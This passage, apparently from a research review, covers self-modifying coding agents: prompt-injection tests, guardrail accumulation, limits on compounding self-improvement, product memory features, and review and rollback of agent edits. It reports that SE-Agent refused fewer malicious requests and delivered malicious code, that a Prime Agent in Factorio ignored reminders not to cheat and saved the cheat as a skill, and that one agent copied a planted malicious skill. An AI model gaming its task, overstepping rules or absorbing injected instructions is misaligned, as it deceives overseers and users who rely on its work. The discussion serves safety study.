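The last three differ by only one or two harmful outcomes, and SecureClaw completed the most work of the three. Surprisingly, the version designed without regard to safety removed well over half of the harm and completed more tasks than any other. Much of the danger seems to have come from poor skills that better library maintenance would have removed anyway.

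### Loops that accumulate safeguards

An agent can also become safer by modifying itself. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file that sets out their core behaviour. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested each with 30 attempts to mislead it through hidden instructions. Successful attempts fell in all four models, from 1 to 0, 11 to 10, 7 to 4 and 16 to 10.

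This probably reflects what the agents had been reading, since 34 of the site's 100 most popular posts were about staying safe. If the popular posts had praised shortcuts, the agents might well have picked those up instead. The starting instructions also mattered, as agents whose original file prioritized security mostly left it unchanged. The test covered only one rewritten file.

In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind RoMeRL, present EVOLVE, a system designed to accumulate safeguards. EVOLVE reviews an agent's planned or recorded actions and classifies them as safe or unsafe. When it meets an unfamiliar risk, it writes a small program to detect it, combines that program with similar ones from earlier cases, has a separate agent audit the result, and stores it for reuse.

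EVOLVE achieved F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.92 across three safety benchmarks and four models. Missed dangers and false alarms both lower F1, which has a maximum of 1. EVOLVE beat four existing guardrail systems in all twelve combinations of benchmark and model. On average, it reused an existing program in more than half of the cases.

Accumulation accounts for only a small part of this. On one benchmark, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.89 without the step that retrieves and combines old programs, and to 0.64 without the step that identifies new kinds of risk. EVOLVE is also a guard separate from the agent, so its results do not show that an agent's own restraint survives self-modification. A guard of this kind could have stopped SE-Agent from delivering malicious code, but it would not have made the agent refuse to write it.

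The safeguards need checking too. More than 20% of the programs that EVOLVE first wrote with DeepSeek and GPT-4o contained security flaws, according to a model that reviewed them. Auditing cut the share of flawed programs from 44.8% to 8.2% for DeepSeek in the programming category, and from 15.9% to 1.9% for GPT-4o in finance. Without the audit, EVOLVE would have stored the flawed programs and combined them with later ones, much as a coding agent does with a bad note.

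## Whether gains compound or level off

Most of the self-modifying systems described so far ended with a better agent than they started with. For gains to compound, the better agent must also make larger improvements to itself than the old one did, given the same time and money. If its improvements get smaller, the gains level off.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) explains why a rising score cannot show whether gains compound or level off. The expected gain from a fixed budget depends on both the improver, the part of the agent that proposes changes, and the system it works on. In a self-modifying agent, the two change together, so a run shows each improver working only on the system of its own round. Gains may shrink because the easy faults are gone, even though the improver is getting better. They may also grow because an unchanged improver has reached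 a system that is easier to improve. Comparing improvers on systems with equal scores doesn't solve the problem, because those systems may not be equally easy to improve. For example, two agents can both score zero, one because it can't do the task and the other because it writes its answers in the wrong format. The same improver will raise the second agent's score far more.

A swap test compares an earlier and a later improver by giving each an identical copy of one system and the same budget. Showing compounding in the strict sense would take a series of these tests in which the later improver's lead keeps growing. Chen and colleagues reviewed 114 studies of self-improving systems. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four included a swap test.

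### The argument for a ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues start from a simple bound. Let $V(z)$ be the quality of a draft $z$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that round $t$ of revision raises the expected quality by at least $\eta_t > 0$. Quality can't exceed 1, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V(z_0)$$

where $z_0$ is the first draft. If the first draft scores 0.6, at most eight rounds can add 0.05 each. Improvement can continue forever only if the gains shrink toward zero.

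The score $V$ cannot exceed 1, which limits the total gain, but gains can still grow for several rounds before they shrink. Suppose round $t$ removes a share $f_t$ of the remaining failures, so that the gain is $f_t(1-V)$. An agent that starts at 0.5 and always removes 20% gains 0.10, then 0.08, then 0.064, although it is no worse at improving than before. If the share instead grows by half each round, from 20% to 30%, 45% and 67.5%, the gains are 0.10, 0.12, 0.126 and 0.104. The share $f_t$ therefore measures improvement more fairly than the raw gain, though it still tends to understate progress because the remaining failures are usually the hard ones.

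Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues divide a self-modifying agent into frozen weights $W$ and a harness $C$ that can change. They assume that rewriting $C$ can widen the set of changes the agent can reach even though $W$ stays fixed, and that no harness the model could build would exceed a ceiling $V^*(W)$. Under these assumptions, total gains cannot exceed $V^*(W) - V(z_0)$, where $V(z_0)$ is the agent's starting value, and raising the ceiling requires new weights. But progress may be uneven. An agent whose gains have nearly stopped might write a script that isolates a test, which lets it check patches it could not check before, and its gains would pick up again.

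The researchers checked the algebra in the proof assistant Lean but, as they acknowledge, did not prove the two assumptions. A scale that ends at 1 always has a ceiling, so the second assumption matters only if $V^*(W)$ is well below 1, and nobody knows how to measure $V^*(W)$. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly notes that its own proofs cannot show that future gains will be small.

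A system that runs more agents and simply picks the best answer has the same limit as the best single agent, though it reaches that limit sooner. Letting the agents vote can beat the best single agent if their mistakes rarely coincide. In an experiment with 30 agents running on Claude models, mistakes often coincided. On 23 of 55 tasks, most of the agents failed.

### Levelling off in practice

Those 55 tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of real bug reports. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave mini-swe-agent four rounds to fix each bug, with two models, three kinds of feedback and five runs of each combination. They tracked the best score so far on each task. On average, it rose by 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029 in rounds two, three and four with Claude Sonnet, and by 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033 with Claude Haiku.

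This is the predicted shape, but it has other possible causes. A solved task adds zero to the average in every later round, and the tasks still unsolved are the harder ones. The loop also stopped as soon as a task passed, so many later rounds never took place. More fundamentally, the agent revised only its patch. Its harness was the same in the fourth round as in the first, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the harness changes.

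The researchers also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted development at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of changed lines fell as the session went on. The same pattern appears in 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools. On average, each commit was about 0.86 times the size of the previous one for those programmers, and 0.77 times with AI. People tend to make the big changes first and polish afterwards, so commits can shrink even if improvement has no ceiling, and a smaller commit can improve the software as much as a larger one.

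Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that could test their explanation, but they have not run it. It would keep the model and tasks fixed and compare four harnesses:

1. The agent has no tools.
2. It can run tests.
3. It can also search the code.
4. It can write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every round would run, even after a success. The researchers would measure the gain per round and the share of tasks solved in at least one of $k$ attempts. If they are right, the first three harnesses will each level off, with higher plateaus for those that widen the agent's reach. Only the fourth could show a plateau that rises during a run. If all four harnesses solve the same share of tasks, these tools do not widen the agent's reach. The tools may widen it, since Live-SWE-agent solved three to five points more of SWE-bench Verified when it could write tools.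 But its published scores do not show whether the gain came from solving newly reachable tasks or from solving the old ones more reliably.

### When usefulness and learning conflict

An agent may also lose the ability to tell whether its changes help. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a "utility–learning tension", in which an edit can raise an agent's measured usefulness while making it harder to learn reliably from the same amount of data.

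One example is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the existing data, so an agent that rewards a good fit may keep raising it. But a polynomial of degree nine can match any labels on ten points, even random ones, so a perfect fit at that degree gives no reason to expect correct labels on new points.

The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree $d$ on a line, it is $d+1$. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that an agent can be guaranteed to learn from a finite sample, whatever distribution the data come from, if and only if the set of all rules it could reach through its own edits has a finite VC dimension.

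They also propose a gate with two conditions. An edit must lower the error on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new version must stay within a family of limited VC dimension chosen in advance. With high probability, each accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, so the number of accepted edits is at most

$$\frac{R(h_0) - R^*}{\tau}$$

where $R(h_0)$ is the starting error and $R^*$ the lowest error possible within the family. With a starting error of 40%, a best possible error of 10% and $\tau$ of five points, the gate can accept at most six edits. Reliable progress of this kind has to stop, for the same reason as in the ceiling argument. The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot weaken the gate.

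The proofs assume independent samples from one fixed distribution and mostly cover one kind of edit at a time. Nobody knows the VC dimension of a language model with an editable harness, and an agent without the guarantee may still learn well in practice. I would not read the result as a forecast for coding agents, but it explains why an agent that keeps adding tools and rules to pass the same fifty tests learns less and less from passing them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to safety training and warns that self-edits chosen for performance could make an agent less responsive to later correction.

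### Curves from published runs

In published runs, gains usually continue but get smaller. *HarnessPro* (2026), which improves a harness for both success and cost, reached 70.0%, 77.0% and 79.0% on SWE-bench Pro in three rounds of one configuration. It removed 23% of the remaining failures in the second round and 9% in the third. The third round also cut the cost per task from $1.66 to $1.26, so pass rates alone don't show all of the progress. The search in *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) stopped after 72 generations because it was no longer finding meaningful gains.

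The number of accepted changes is poor evidence of progress, because a search can accept changes that scored higher only by luck. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, one search accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, the last at step 85, and raised its score from 0.703 to 0.778. Two more runs accepted two and four. Chen and colleagues calculate that if none of the 99 proposals were better than the original, a search that accepts every higher score would still accept about 4.2 of them. The three runs average 4.3, but the match may be a coincidence, because the calculation makes the unrealistic assumption that errors are independent.

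*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) uses the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine to test whether gains compound. On SWE-bench, higher-scoring parent agents did not produce larger improvements. For every ten points added to a parent's score, the gain from the next edit was 1.5 points smaller (interval from 3.5 points smaller to 0.2 larger). A typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six.

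He then simulated the search with edits that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, but had no effect on average. With the original selection rules, the best simulated agent reached a median score of 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Selection among such edits could therefore explain the whole rise, though other explanations remain possible. Self-editing agents scored 11 points higher than agents edited by a fixed agent, but this is compatible with the selection explanation because the self-editing agents also broke themselves less often.

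The most direct test comes from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. Their system revises an agent's training data, harness and weights, and also rewrites the instructions that guide those revisions. After one round of improvement, they made two copies of the improved agent, which ran on the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The original improver worked on one copy and the rewritten improver on the other, with equal budgets. They then let both continue to a fifth round. The gains, averaged over two coding benchmarks and two of science and mathematics, were:

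| Improver | Round 2 | Round 5 | Total after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 points | 0.7 points | 20.7 points |
| Rewritten after each round | 7.2 points | 1.4 points | 26.2 points |

The second round is a proper swap test, and the rewritten improver did better in it, so self-modification had made the system better at improving itself. Its gains still fell by four-fifths over the next three rounds, and not only because there was less room to improve. By my calculation from the average scores, the rewritten improver removed about 15% of the remaining failures in the second round and about 4% in the fifth. The later gains cannot show whether the improver itself kept getting better, because the two copies differ after the second round.

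Tan and colleagues also ran three rounds with six leading models whose weights they could not change. The average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 80.0% to 91.3%. The rounds added 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points, or 36%, 22% and 12% of the failures remaining before each round. Tan and colleagues call these results compounding because every round added something, but by the stricter definition they are levelling off.

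Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents showed a similar pattern. Experience from other tasks gave them a large lead after 50 attempts but almost none after 200.

### Better models make better improvers

In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, Xue and Yang (2026) asked one model, the optimizer, to improve a written skill for another model, and measured how much the optimizer's ability mattered. In their open-ended method, the optimizer decided which tests to run, what to change and when to stop. They compared this method with GEPA and with SkillOpt, a fixed procedure that allows only small edits and keeps those that raise a validation score.

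With GPT-5.5 as the optimizer, the open-ended method won 12 of 14 comparisons, tied one and lost one by 0.21 percentage points. Xue and Yang then tried weaker optimizers on two of the benchmarks, always improving a skill for the small model Qwen3.5-4B:

| Benchmark | Method | Qwen3.5-4B as optimizer | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | Open-ended | No valid action | 49.2% | 65.3% |
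| LiveMath | SkillOpt | 55.6% | 58.9% | 61.3% |
| SearchQA | Open-ended | No valid action | 68.1% | 75.1% |
| SearchQA | SkillOpt | 65.8% | 71.6% | 72.2% |

The medium model did better with SkillOpt's fixed procedure, while the strongest model, GPT-5.5, did better with the open-ended method. Replacing the medium model with GPT-5.5 added 16.1 and 7.1 points to the open-ended method's scores but only 2.4 and 0.6 to SkillOpt's. GPT-5.5 could not get the same results by rewriting the skill once from general knowledge. On LiveMath, the small model scored lower with that rewrite than with the original skill.

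According to *Dalek* (2026), the average performance of STOP, an early self-improving program, rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues take Xue and Yang's result as support for their ceiling, since a freer process helps only as far as the model allows. But the result may also weaken their conclusion, because if stronger models make much better use of freedom, each new model should be a better improver than the last. Xue and Yang tested only one step of that process, since they gave the better skill to the small model, which did not make GPT-5.5 a better optimizer.

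### Training the next model on the agent's work

The ceiling $V^*(W)$ depends on the weights, which developers regularly replace. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the Meta-Harness team) describes how an agent's own edits could help raise the ceiling. A better harness lets a model produce better trajectories than it could alone. Developers train the next model on those trajectories, and that model can then build a better harness. If the training works, behavior that once required a harness becomes part of the weights, and the ceiling rises.

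The paper tests only the first half of this loop. For each of 30 invented machine-learning projects, a model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for dividing the work among several agents, guided by a judge's comparison of each result with the previous one. With instructions revised twice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its "high" reasoning setting won 20 of 30 comparisons against the same model at its maximum setting. With Claude Opus 4.8, the revised instructions also beat a built-in multi-agent mode, at up to 60% lower cost. But language models did all the judging. The researchers also trained no new model, so it is unknown whether these trajectories would make good training data.

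Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, did change the weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised the harness of the open model gpt-oss-120b until progress stalled, then chose a training method and updated gpt-oss-120b's weights:

| Task | Start | Harness changes only | With weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying criminal charges in Chinese cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Removing noise from gene data (0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |
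| Fast graphics-processor code (higher is faster) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |

The weight updates improved on the harness plateau in all three tasks, but this is weaker evidence of a ceiling on harness gains than it appears. For the legal task, the paper describes a training reward based on scripts run against the test cases, so 70.1% is not a held-out result. On the gene data, the key improvement was a two-line step that rounds the output to whole, non-negative numbers. A harness could easily have included those lines, so the harness search had stalled before reaching a limit of the model. Hebbar and colleagues also did not test what the same computation would have achieved if spent on more harness changes. The graphics code provides the best evidence for updating the weights, since running time fell from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds.

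None of this tests compounding, because the improver, Claude, stayed the same throughout. Hebbar and colleagues also warn that because the harness and the weights both adapt to the same scoring rule, together they may exploit its faults in ways that neither would alone.

*Harness-S* (2026) trains a single model on behaviours from several fixed harnesses. *HELIX* (2026) proposes a full cycle between model and harness. Tan and colleagues' system comes closest to running such a cycle because it revises both the model and the harness, and its gains still fell. However, its training starts from the same base model each time and makes only small additions to the weights, so its results are weak evidence of what a newly trained, stronger model would do.

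Even a complete loop would raise the limit on performance without removing it, because every new model has its own limit. Whether gains compound would then depend on whether each new model raises the limit by more or less than the one before.

### The case for acceleration

The case for acceleration rests partly on Tan and colleagues' swap test, in which a system that had rewritten its improver gained almost 50% more from the same starting point. Xue and Yang's results suggest that stronger models will make better use of this freedom to rewrite themselves. Coding agents also already help to build their successors. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase as of May 2026. If those agents speed up the work that produces the next model, the loop through new weights is already running, with people still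 involved.

On this view, the curves flatten mostly because of how the tests are designed. Any score capped at 100% has to flatten eventually, and most experiments run for only a few rounds with a fixed model. Acceleration also doesn't have to last forever to matter, since a ceiling far above today's agents would leave room for many rounds of growing gains.

### The case for levelling off

The cap on scores explains only part of the decline, because the share of remaining failures that each round removes has also fallen. In Tan and colleagues' main experiment, this share fell even though the system kept rewriting its improver and could change the model's weights. A better improver made the gains larger and delayed the plateau by one round, but did not reverse the trend.

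A plausible reason for gains to level off is that many harness edits repair a limited number of defects, such as a clumsy editing tool, a badly formatted answer or an overflowing context window. Once an agent has fixed its editing tool, that fix can't raise its score again.

Training on the agent's own work may also be limited by the abilities the model already has. Tan and colleagues argue that data, harness and training can only rearrange those abilities unless information comes in from outside. Test results count as outside information, so this argument is weaker for coding than for most other work. It applies more to qualities that tests measure poorly, such as whether a design will be easy to maintain in two years.

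For agents with frozen weights, I think the case for levelling off is much stronger, mainly because the best controlled experiment found that gains shrank even as the improver got better. For loops that include training new models, the published experiments are too short and incomplete to favour either side. A useful test would give several successive models the same old agent to improve, with the same budget and a benchmark that none of them comes close to solving. Compounding would require each model's lead over its predecessor to be larger than the previous lead, and to depend on the work that earlier agents had done on the models themselves.

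## Self-modification in products, and how changes are reviewed and undone

Coding agents that people can install today change less of themselves than research systems. Zhou and colleagues compared 14 products as of September 2026. Eleven mainly keep memories, skills or other context between sessions, and three allow lasting changes to the harness. None documents a way to update the model's weights from a user's repository. Notes and files suit a product because the maker can limit them to one user or project, and changes to them are easier to undo than changes to weights.

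### What the agents write, and when

In Claude Code, people write most of `CLAUDE.md`, and the agent keeps separate notes called auto memory. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the agent saves build commands, debugging insights and preferences that it judges will be useful later. It writes them as text files in the user's home directory. At the start of each session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, and the agent opens more detailed files as needed. The interface shows "Writing memory" when the agent saves a note, but Anthropic describes no approval step.

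According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then summarises it into memory in the background. OpenAI advises users to use `AGENTS.md` for any rule that must always apply, and not to rely on editing the memory files by hand.

GitHub Copilot stores two kinds of memory. Preferences follow one user across projects, while facts about a repository are shared with everyone who uses Copilot's memory there, so one developer's session can change how a colleague's agent behaves. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a permission prompt that shows which kind the agent is about to store. The feature was optional at first, but in March GitHub announced that it would be on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). In companies, an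 administrator has to enable it first.

*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source harness from August 2026 that gives the agent more to edit. The agent can change prompt notes, memories, skills and specifications for subagents, which are further agents that take on part of a job. It can make an edit itself or call `/refine`, which has a model read the trajectory and propose a small change. The harness applies the change between turns and rebuilds the prompt around a base text that the agent cannot alter. An edit lasts for one session unless the agent or user makes it global.

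Prime Intellect's announcement, *Prime Agent*, shows the agent storing a memory called "flaky test pattern", with the advice to retry three times before failing, and then turning the pattern into a skill. In the earlier online shop example, the same advice would have hidden the race condition.

| Product | What the agent writes | When | Approval | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Notes on commands, debugging, design and preferences | During a session; on by default | None described | Edit or delete the files, or turn memory off |
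| Codex | Summaries, lasting entries and supporting evidence | After a conversation goes idle; off by default | None described for single entries | Turn memory off, or clear all of it with a debugging command |
| GitHub Copilot | Repository facts and user preferences | When the agent finds something useful; on by default for individuals | Permission prompt | Users and repository owners delete entries; unused ones expire |
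| Prime Agent | Prompt notes, memories, skills and subagent specifications | Between turns | None described | Delete the entry, or roll back an edit by its ID |

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, is stricter. Zhou and colleagues report that it drafts memory changes and new skills automatically but applies them only after the user approves. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, creates and updates skills from experience. OpenClaw, a community project, keeps workspace context across sessions. In the Moltbook experiment described earlier, its agents could even rewrite the file that sets out their core behaviour.

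### Warp's two skills

Warp, which makes a terminal with built-in coding agents, has a person review proposed changes before they take effect. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) traces the method to complaints from Warp's engineers that its code review agent's comments were unhelpful. Rewriting the prompt by hand after each failure helped, but became too much work as use grew. The feedback engineers gave the agent was lost when the session ended.

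Warp now gives each of these agents two skills. The task skill contains the instructions for the job. The improver skill runs on a schedule, compares the agent's output with people's responses to it, and proposes an edit to the task skill. Segner follows one such edit for the agent that sorts new bug reports and requests:

1. Somebody files an issue on GitHub. This starts the agent, which uses the task skill to research the code, assign labels and suggest a direction for the fix.
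2. The agent leaves out the label "ready to spec", which tells contributors that they can start writing specifications. A maintainer points this out in a comment on the issue and explains why the label belongs there.
3. At its next scheduled run, the improver skill uses a script to collect recent issues with feedback. The agent reads a summary of them.
4. The agent drafts the smallest edit that captures the feedback and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can discuss before it takes effect. The description explains which comments prompted the edit.
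5. A person reviews the pull request and merges it. The next time the agent sorts an issue, it loads the new version of the task skill.

With invented wording, the reviewer might see this:

```
- Use "ready to spec" when the issue includes an agreed design.
+ Use "ready to spec" when the issue describes a real problem,
+ even if nobody has settled the exact interface.
```

A maintainer can read this in a few seconds, but the text doesn't show what the agent will do with it. Under the new rule, the agent might also put the label on vague complaints that nobody could write a specification for. One way to find out is to run both versions of the skill on fifty old issues and attach the differences to the pull request. Segner similarly recommends comparing outputs with known good ones wherever they exist. Where they don't, Warp suggests taking feedback only from people who know the subject.

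Warp also assumes that some feedback will be wrong, and keeps a person involved either when feedback comes in or at the final review. Segner reports no before-and-after measurements, so the account is evidence that the procedure is workable but not that the agents improved. The recursion is also limited because the improver skill in this example edits only the task skill, not itself.

### Tools for checking a change

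Warp can use ordinary code review because its skills are files in a repository. Version control records who changed a line and when, and can restore the old text. Project instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` usually get the same protection. Claude Code also removes certain comments from `CLAUDE.md` before the model sees the file, so a team can record the reason for each instruction without using up context. Chakrabarti's experiment suggests that such comments help people and agents delete lines later.

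Automatic memory mostly bypasses this process. Claude Code and Codex keep it in the user's home directory, so a new note doesn't appear in any pull request. Claude Code's notes also stay on one machine, so two developers' agents can work on the same repository with different or even contradictory notes.

A provenance label records where a note came from. Prime Agent stores the trigger and the intended effect of each edit. Labels like these help a developer find every note from a bad session, but a note with an accurate label may still contain the wrong lesson. Codex has a setting that excludes conversations from memory if the agent used web search or other outside tools, which makes it harder for text on a web page to become a lasting memory.

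Copilot's labels are more useful because the agent can check them against the code. GitHub (2026) gives the example of a version number that must match in three files. Copilot stores this fact with the file and line number of each copy and the reason they must match. Before using the fact, the agent looks up those lines in the current branch. If they contradict the fact or no longer exist, the agent is instructed to store a corrected version.

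GitHub tested this by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents found and corrected them in every case, though GitHub does not give the number of cases. These were the easiest falsehoods to catch because the evidence against them was in the repository. If the shop's note about flaky tests cited the email test, the agent would see that this test does use a slow server and might well accept advice that is wrong for every other test. The check also depends on the model following an instruction to verify, so it could fail in the same ways as any other instruction.

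*MemDev-Bench* (2026) tested memory systems on the histories of real repositories and found that memory helped agents locate and edit code, but also made them fail some tasks they could otherwise solve. Most of these failures happened because the agent reused a memory without reconsidering whether it applied. Checking a memory's citation would not reveal this problem, because a fact can be true of the code and still be irrelevant to the present task.

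In everyday use, Copilot's memory seems to help overall. In GitHub's randomised comparisons, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memories and 83% without them. Positive feedback on its code reviews rose from 75% to 77%. GitHub calls both differences highly significant. Both measures reflect whether developers liked the work at the time, so they would miss a habit that causes trouble months later.

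Expiry dates remove notes that nobody thinks to delete. GitHub deletes a Copilot memory after 28 days without use, and the 28 days may restart whenever the agent validates and uses the memory. Like the usage-based deletion described earlier, this leaves in place a harmful note that the agent keeps using. It would also delete a useful note about a yearly release long before anyone needed it again.

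Some makers also pin text, such as Prime Agent's base prompt, so that the agent or user cannot remove it. In Claude Code, an organisation can install a central `CLAUDE.md` that individual settings cannot exclude. Pinning guarantees only that the text is present. Anthropic says Claude treats these files as context, may not follow them strictly, and may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. A self-written note could therefore still weaken a pinned rule. Anthropic recommends permission settings or a hook for anything that must never happen. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, whatever the model decides.

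### How often people look

All of these tools depend on somebody using them. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang teams mentioned earlier) interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents on several projects, and reviewed their conversation logs, instruction files and stored memories with them. Eleven rarely inspected individual memory entries. Ten usually checked the memory only after something had gone wrong, and none maintained it continuously. One developer opened the list of Codex memories during the interview and found more than a thousand lines, many of them details of how past tasks had run.

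The developers could not tell from the list which entries had affected a piece of work. Seven had tried asking the agent to repeat what it remembered, but this relies on the agent's own account. Ten typically copied their old context documents into new projects with little revision, which often caused unexpected behaviour. All 12 wanted the agent to ask before it stored anything.

The interviews covered a small group, so the proportions may not hold for developers in general. But they are consistent with Chakrabarti's finding from commit histories that most instructions were likely to stay in the file permanently. If review depends on people choosing to open a folder, most bad notes will probably remain until they cause a visible mistake.

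The team then built MemoSync so that developers can review memories as they work. Before each turn, it shows proposed memories for approval, along with any that look outdated or contradictory. It also lists the memories the agent is about to use and lets the developer change the selection. After the turn, a separate model call checks whether the agent followed each one. In the paper's example, a stored rule requires prices in whole cents, but the agent enters 12.5 for an order of $12.50. The check flags this even though the agent never mentioned the rule.

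In an experiment with 132 participants, MemoSync users did better on two web development projects than people with automatic memory or a shared instruction file. They inspected and corrected the memory much more often but did not report a heavier workload. An exploratory analysis suggested that they mainly benefited from knowing more accurately what the agent remembered. The experiment lasted about two hours per person, though, and people who read prompts carefully in a study may later dismiss them by habit. Nine developers also used MemoSync on their own projects for a week and fitted the reviews into their normal work. This is encouraging, but a week is too short to rule out that people will eventually stop reading the prompts.

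### Why undoing a change is incomplete

Suppose a developer at the shop finally finds the note about flaky tests and deletes it three weeks after the agent wrote it. Several other things remain:

- The race condition is still in the code that reserves stock.
- A skill for preparing releases, which the agent wrote in the second week, includes a step to rerun failed tests.
- The old trajectories are still stored, so the agent could infer the same rule again.

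Codex's developers seem to have anticipated the third problem, error reproduction. *Commit graph*, a mirror of Codex's development log, includes an entry from around the start of March 2026 for a command that clears all memories. This remedy is crude because it removes the good memories too. The command also marks old conversations so that Codex does not summarise them again. Otherwise, the next background run could recreate what the user had just deleted.

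Parts of a harmful skill can also survive its removal. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which removing harmful skills recovered only part of the lost performance, because later skills had already inherited their mistakes. In another study they cite, an agent copied parts of a planted malicious skill into new skills of its own, which stayed in the library after the original was gone.

Prime Agent's rollback by ID has the same limit. In a run of Factorio, a game about building factories, the agent found commands that put resources straight into its machines. It used them despite a recurring reminder not to cheat, then saved the trick as a skill. Restoring an earlier version of the harness would remove the skill, but not the factory the agent had built with it or any later notes based on the inflated results. Karten and colleagues call for rollback that people can audit, narrower permissions,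 and independent checks of the game's state. The last two could have stopped the trick before the agent saved it.

A better record allows a fuller cleanup of mistakes in an agent's memory. *PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes a system that never edits its history. It adds each issue, attempted solution, fix and decision to a permanent log, and a fixed program builds the agent's summaries from that log. If a developer marks an entry as replaced, the program can rebuild the summaries without it, and without using a model that might reintroduce the mistake. This corrects the memory but not the code the agent wrote in the meantime. Malo and Qiu have tested the system mainly by using it themselves for six months, and have yet to measure whether it prevents repeated failures.

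To find the affected code, the developer would need to know which notes were in context during each session and which commits came out of it. If the agent retrieved a bad note in only six sessions, the developer would have just those six to review. Bad advice in `AGENTS.md` is harder to undo because the harness loads the file in every session. At ten sessions per working day, three weeks would leave 150 sessions to check, most of which would have turned out the same without the bad line.

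Turning off a memory feature can leave even the original entries in place. When an administrator disables Copilot's memory for a repository, the agent stops reading and storing facts, but GitHub does not delete the existing ones. The owner has to delete them separately.

### When an agent needs a new safety assessment

Companies test new models for dangerous abilities before release, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that the timing of these tests leaves a gap. By their reading, the safety frameworks that Anthropic and Google DeepMind updated in 2026, and OpenAI's from April 2025, tie new assessments mostly to events in training, such as a finished run or a large increase in computing power. An agent with frozen weights can rewrite its tools and workflow between assessments without any such event. They therefore want auditors to track whether the harness is extending itself, because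 in their theory such self-extension could keep gains from levelling off.

The gap is narrower than this suggests. OpenAI's framework also covers agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do, as well as significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, lists access to additional tools and changed integration into other systems among the reasons to update a model's safety report. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, and it is unclear whether a rewritten harness counts as a substantial modification.

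But these rules mainly apply to model developers. If a customer's agent adds six skills and a new retry rule overnight, the model's developer may never hear about it. A trigger that refers to tools or integration works only if somebody notices the change and judges it important enough.

Testers already give models strong harnesses, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept, so their results should cover what an agent could build for itself later, as long as the test harness stays better than the agent's own. That is hard to guarantee, because a tester can't easily know in advance which abilities a better harness will bring out. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, Karten and colleagues report 95.5% with Prime Agent, compared with a baseline of 30%. The baseline comes from published results and not from a matched run, so the gap may overstate the effect of the harness. In their experiments on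 training a small language model faster, the choice of harness made little difference.

Ordinary updates can also change an agent's performance. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, another coding agent, in which quality went up and down although the model stayed the same.

Testing a model with a strong harness helps measure what it can do, but the agent's own notes can change what it is willing to do. SE-Agent's model, for example, refused far fewer malicious requests once it had summaries of ordinary bug fixes. A test with better tools but an empty memory would not have shown this.

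Repeating a full assessment after every edit would be too expensive, and most edits are harmless. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion would raise false alarms, because a harness can grow without producing lasting gains. A more practical rule might match the review to how much of the agent's work a change can affect, as Zhou and colleagues suggest for setting the strictness of a gate. A new fact about one repository would need only a check against the code. A change to the agent's tools, permissions or validation steps would trigger a short, fixed set of safety tests on the whole agent, with its current memory loaded. Small edits can add up, so the same tests would also have to run on a schedule. The team that operates the agent is in the best position to run these checks, since it can see both the edits and the memory.
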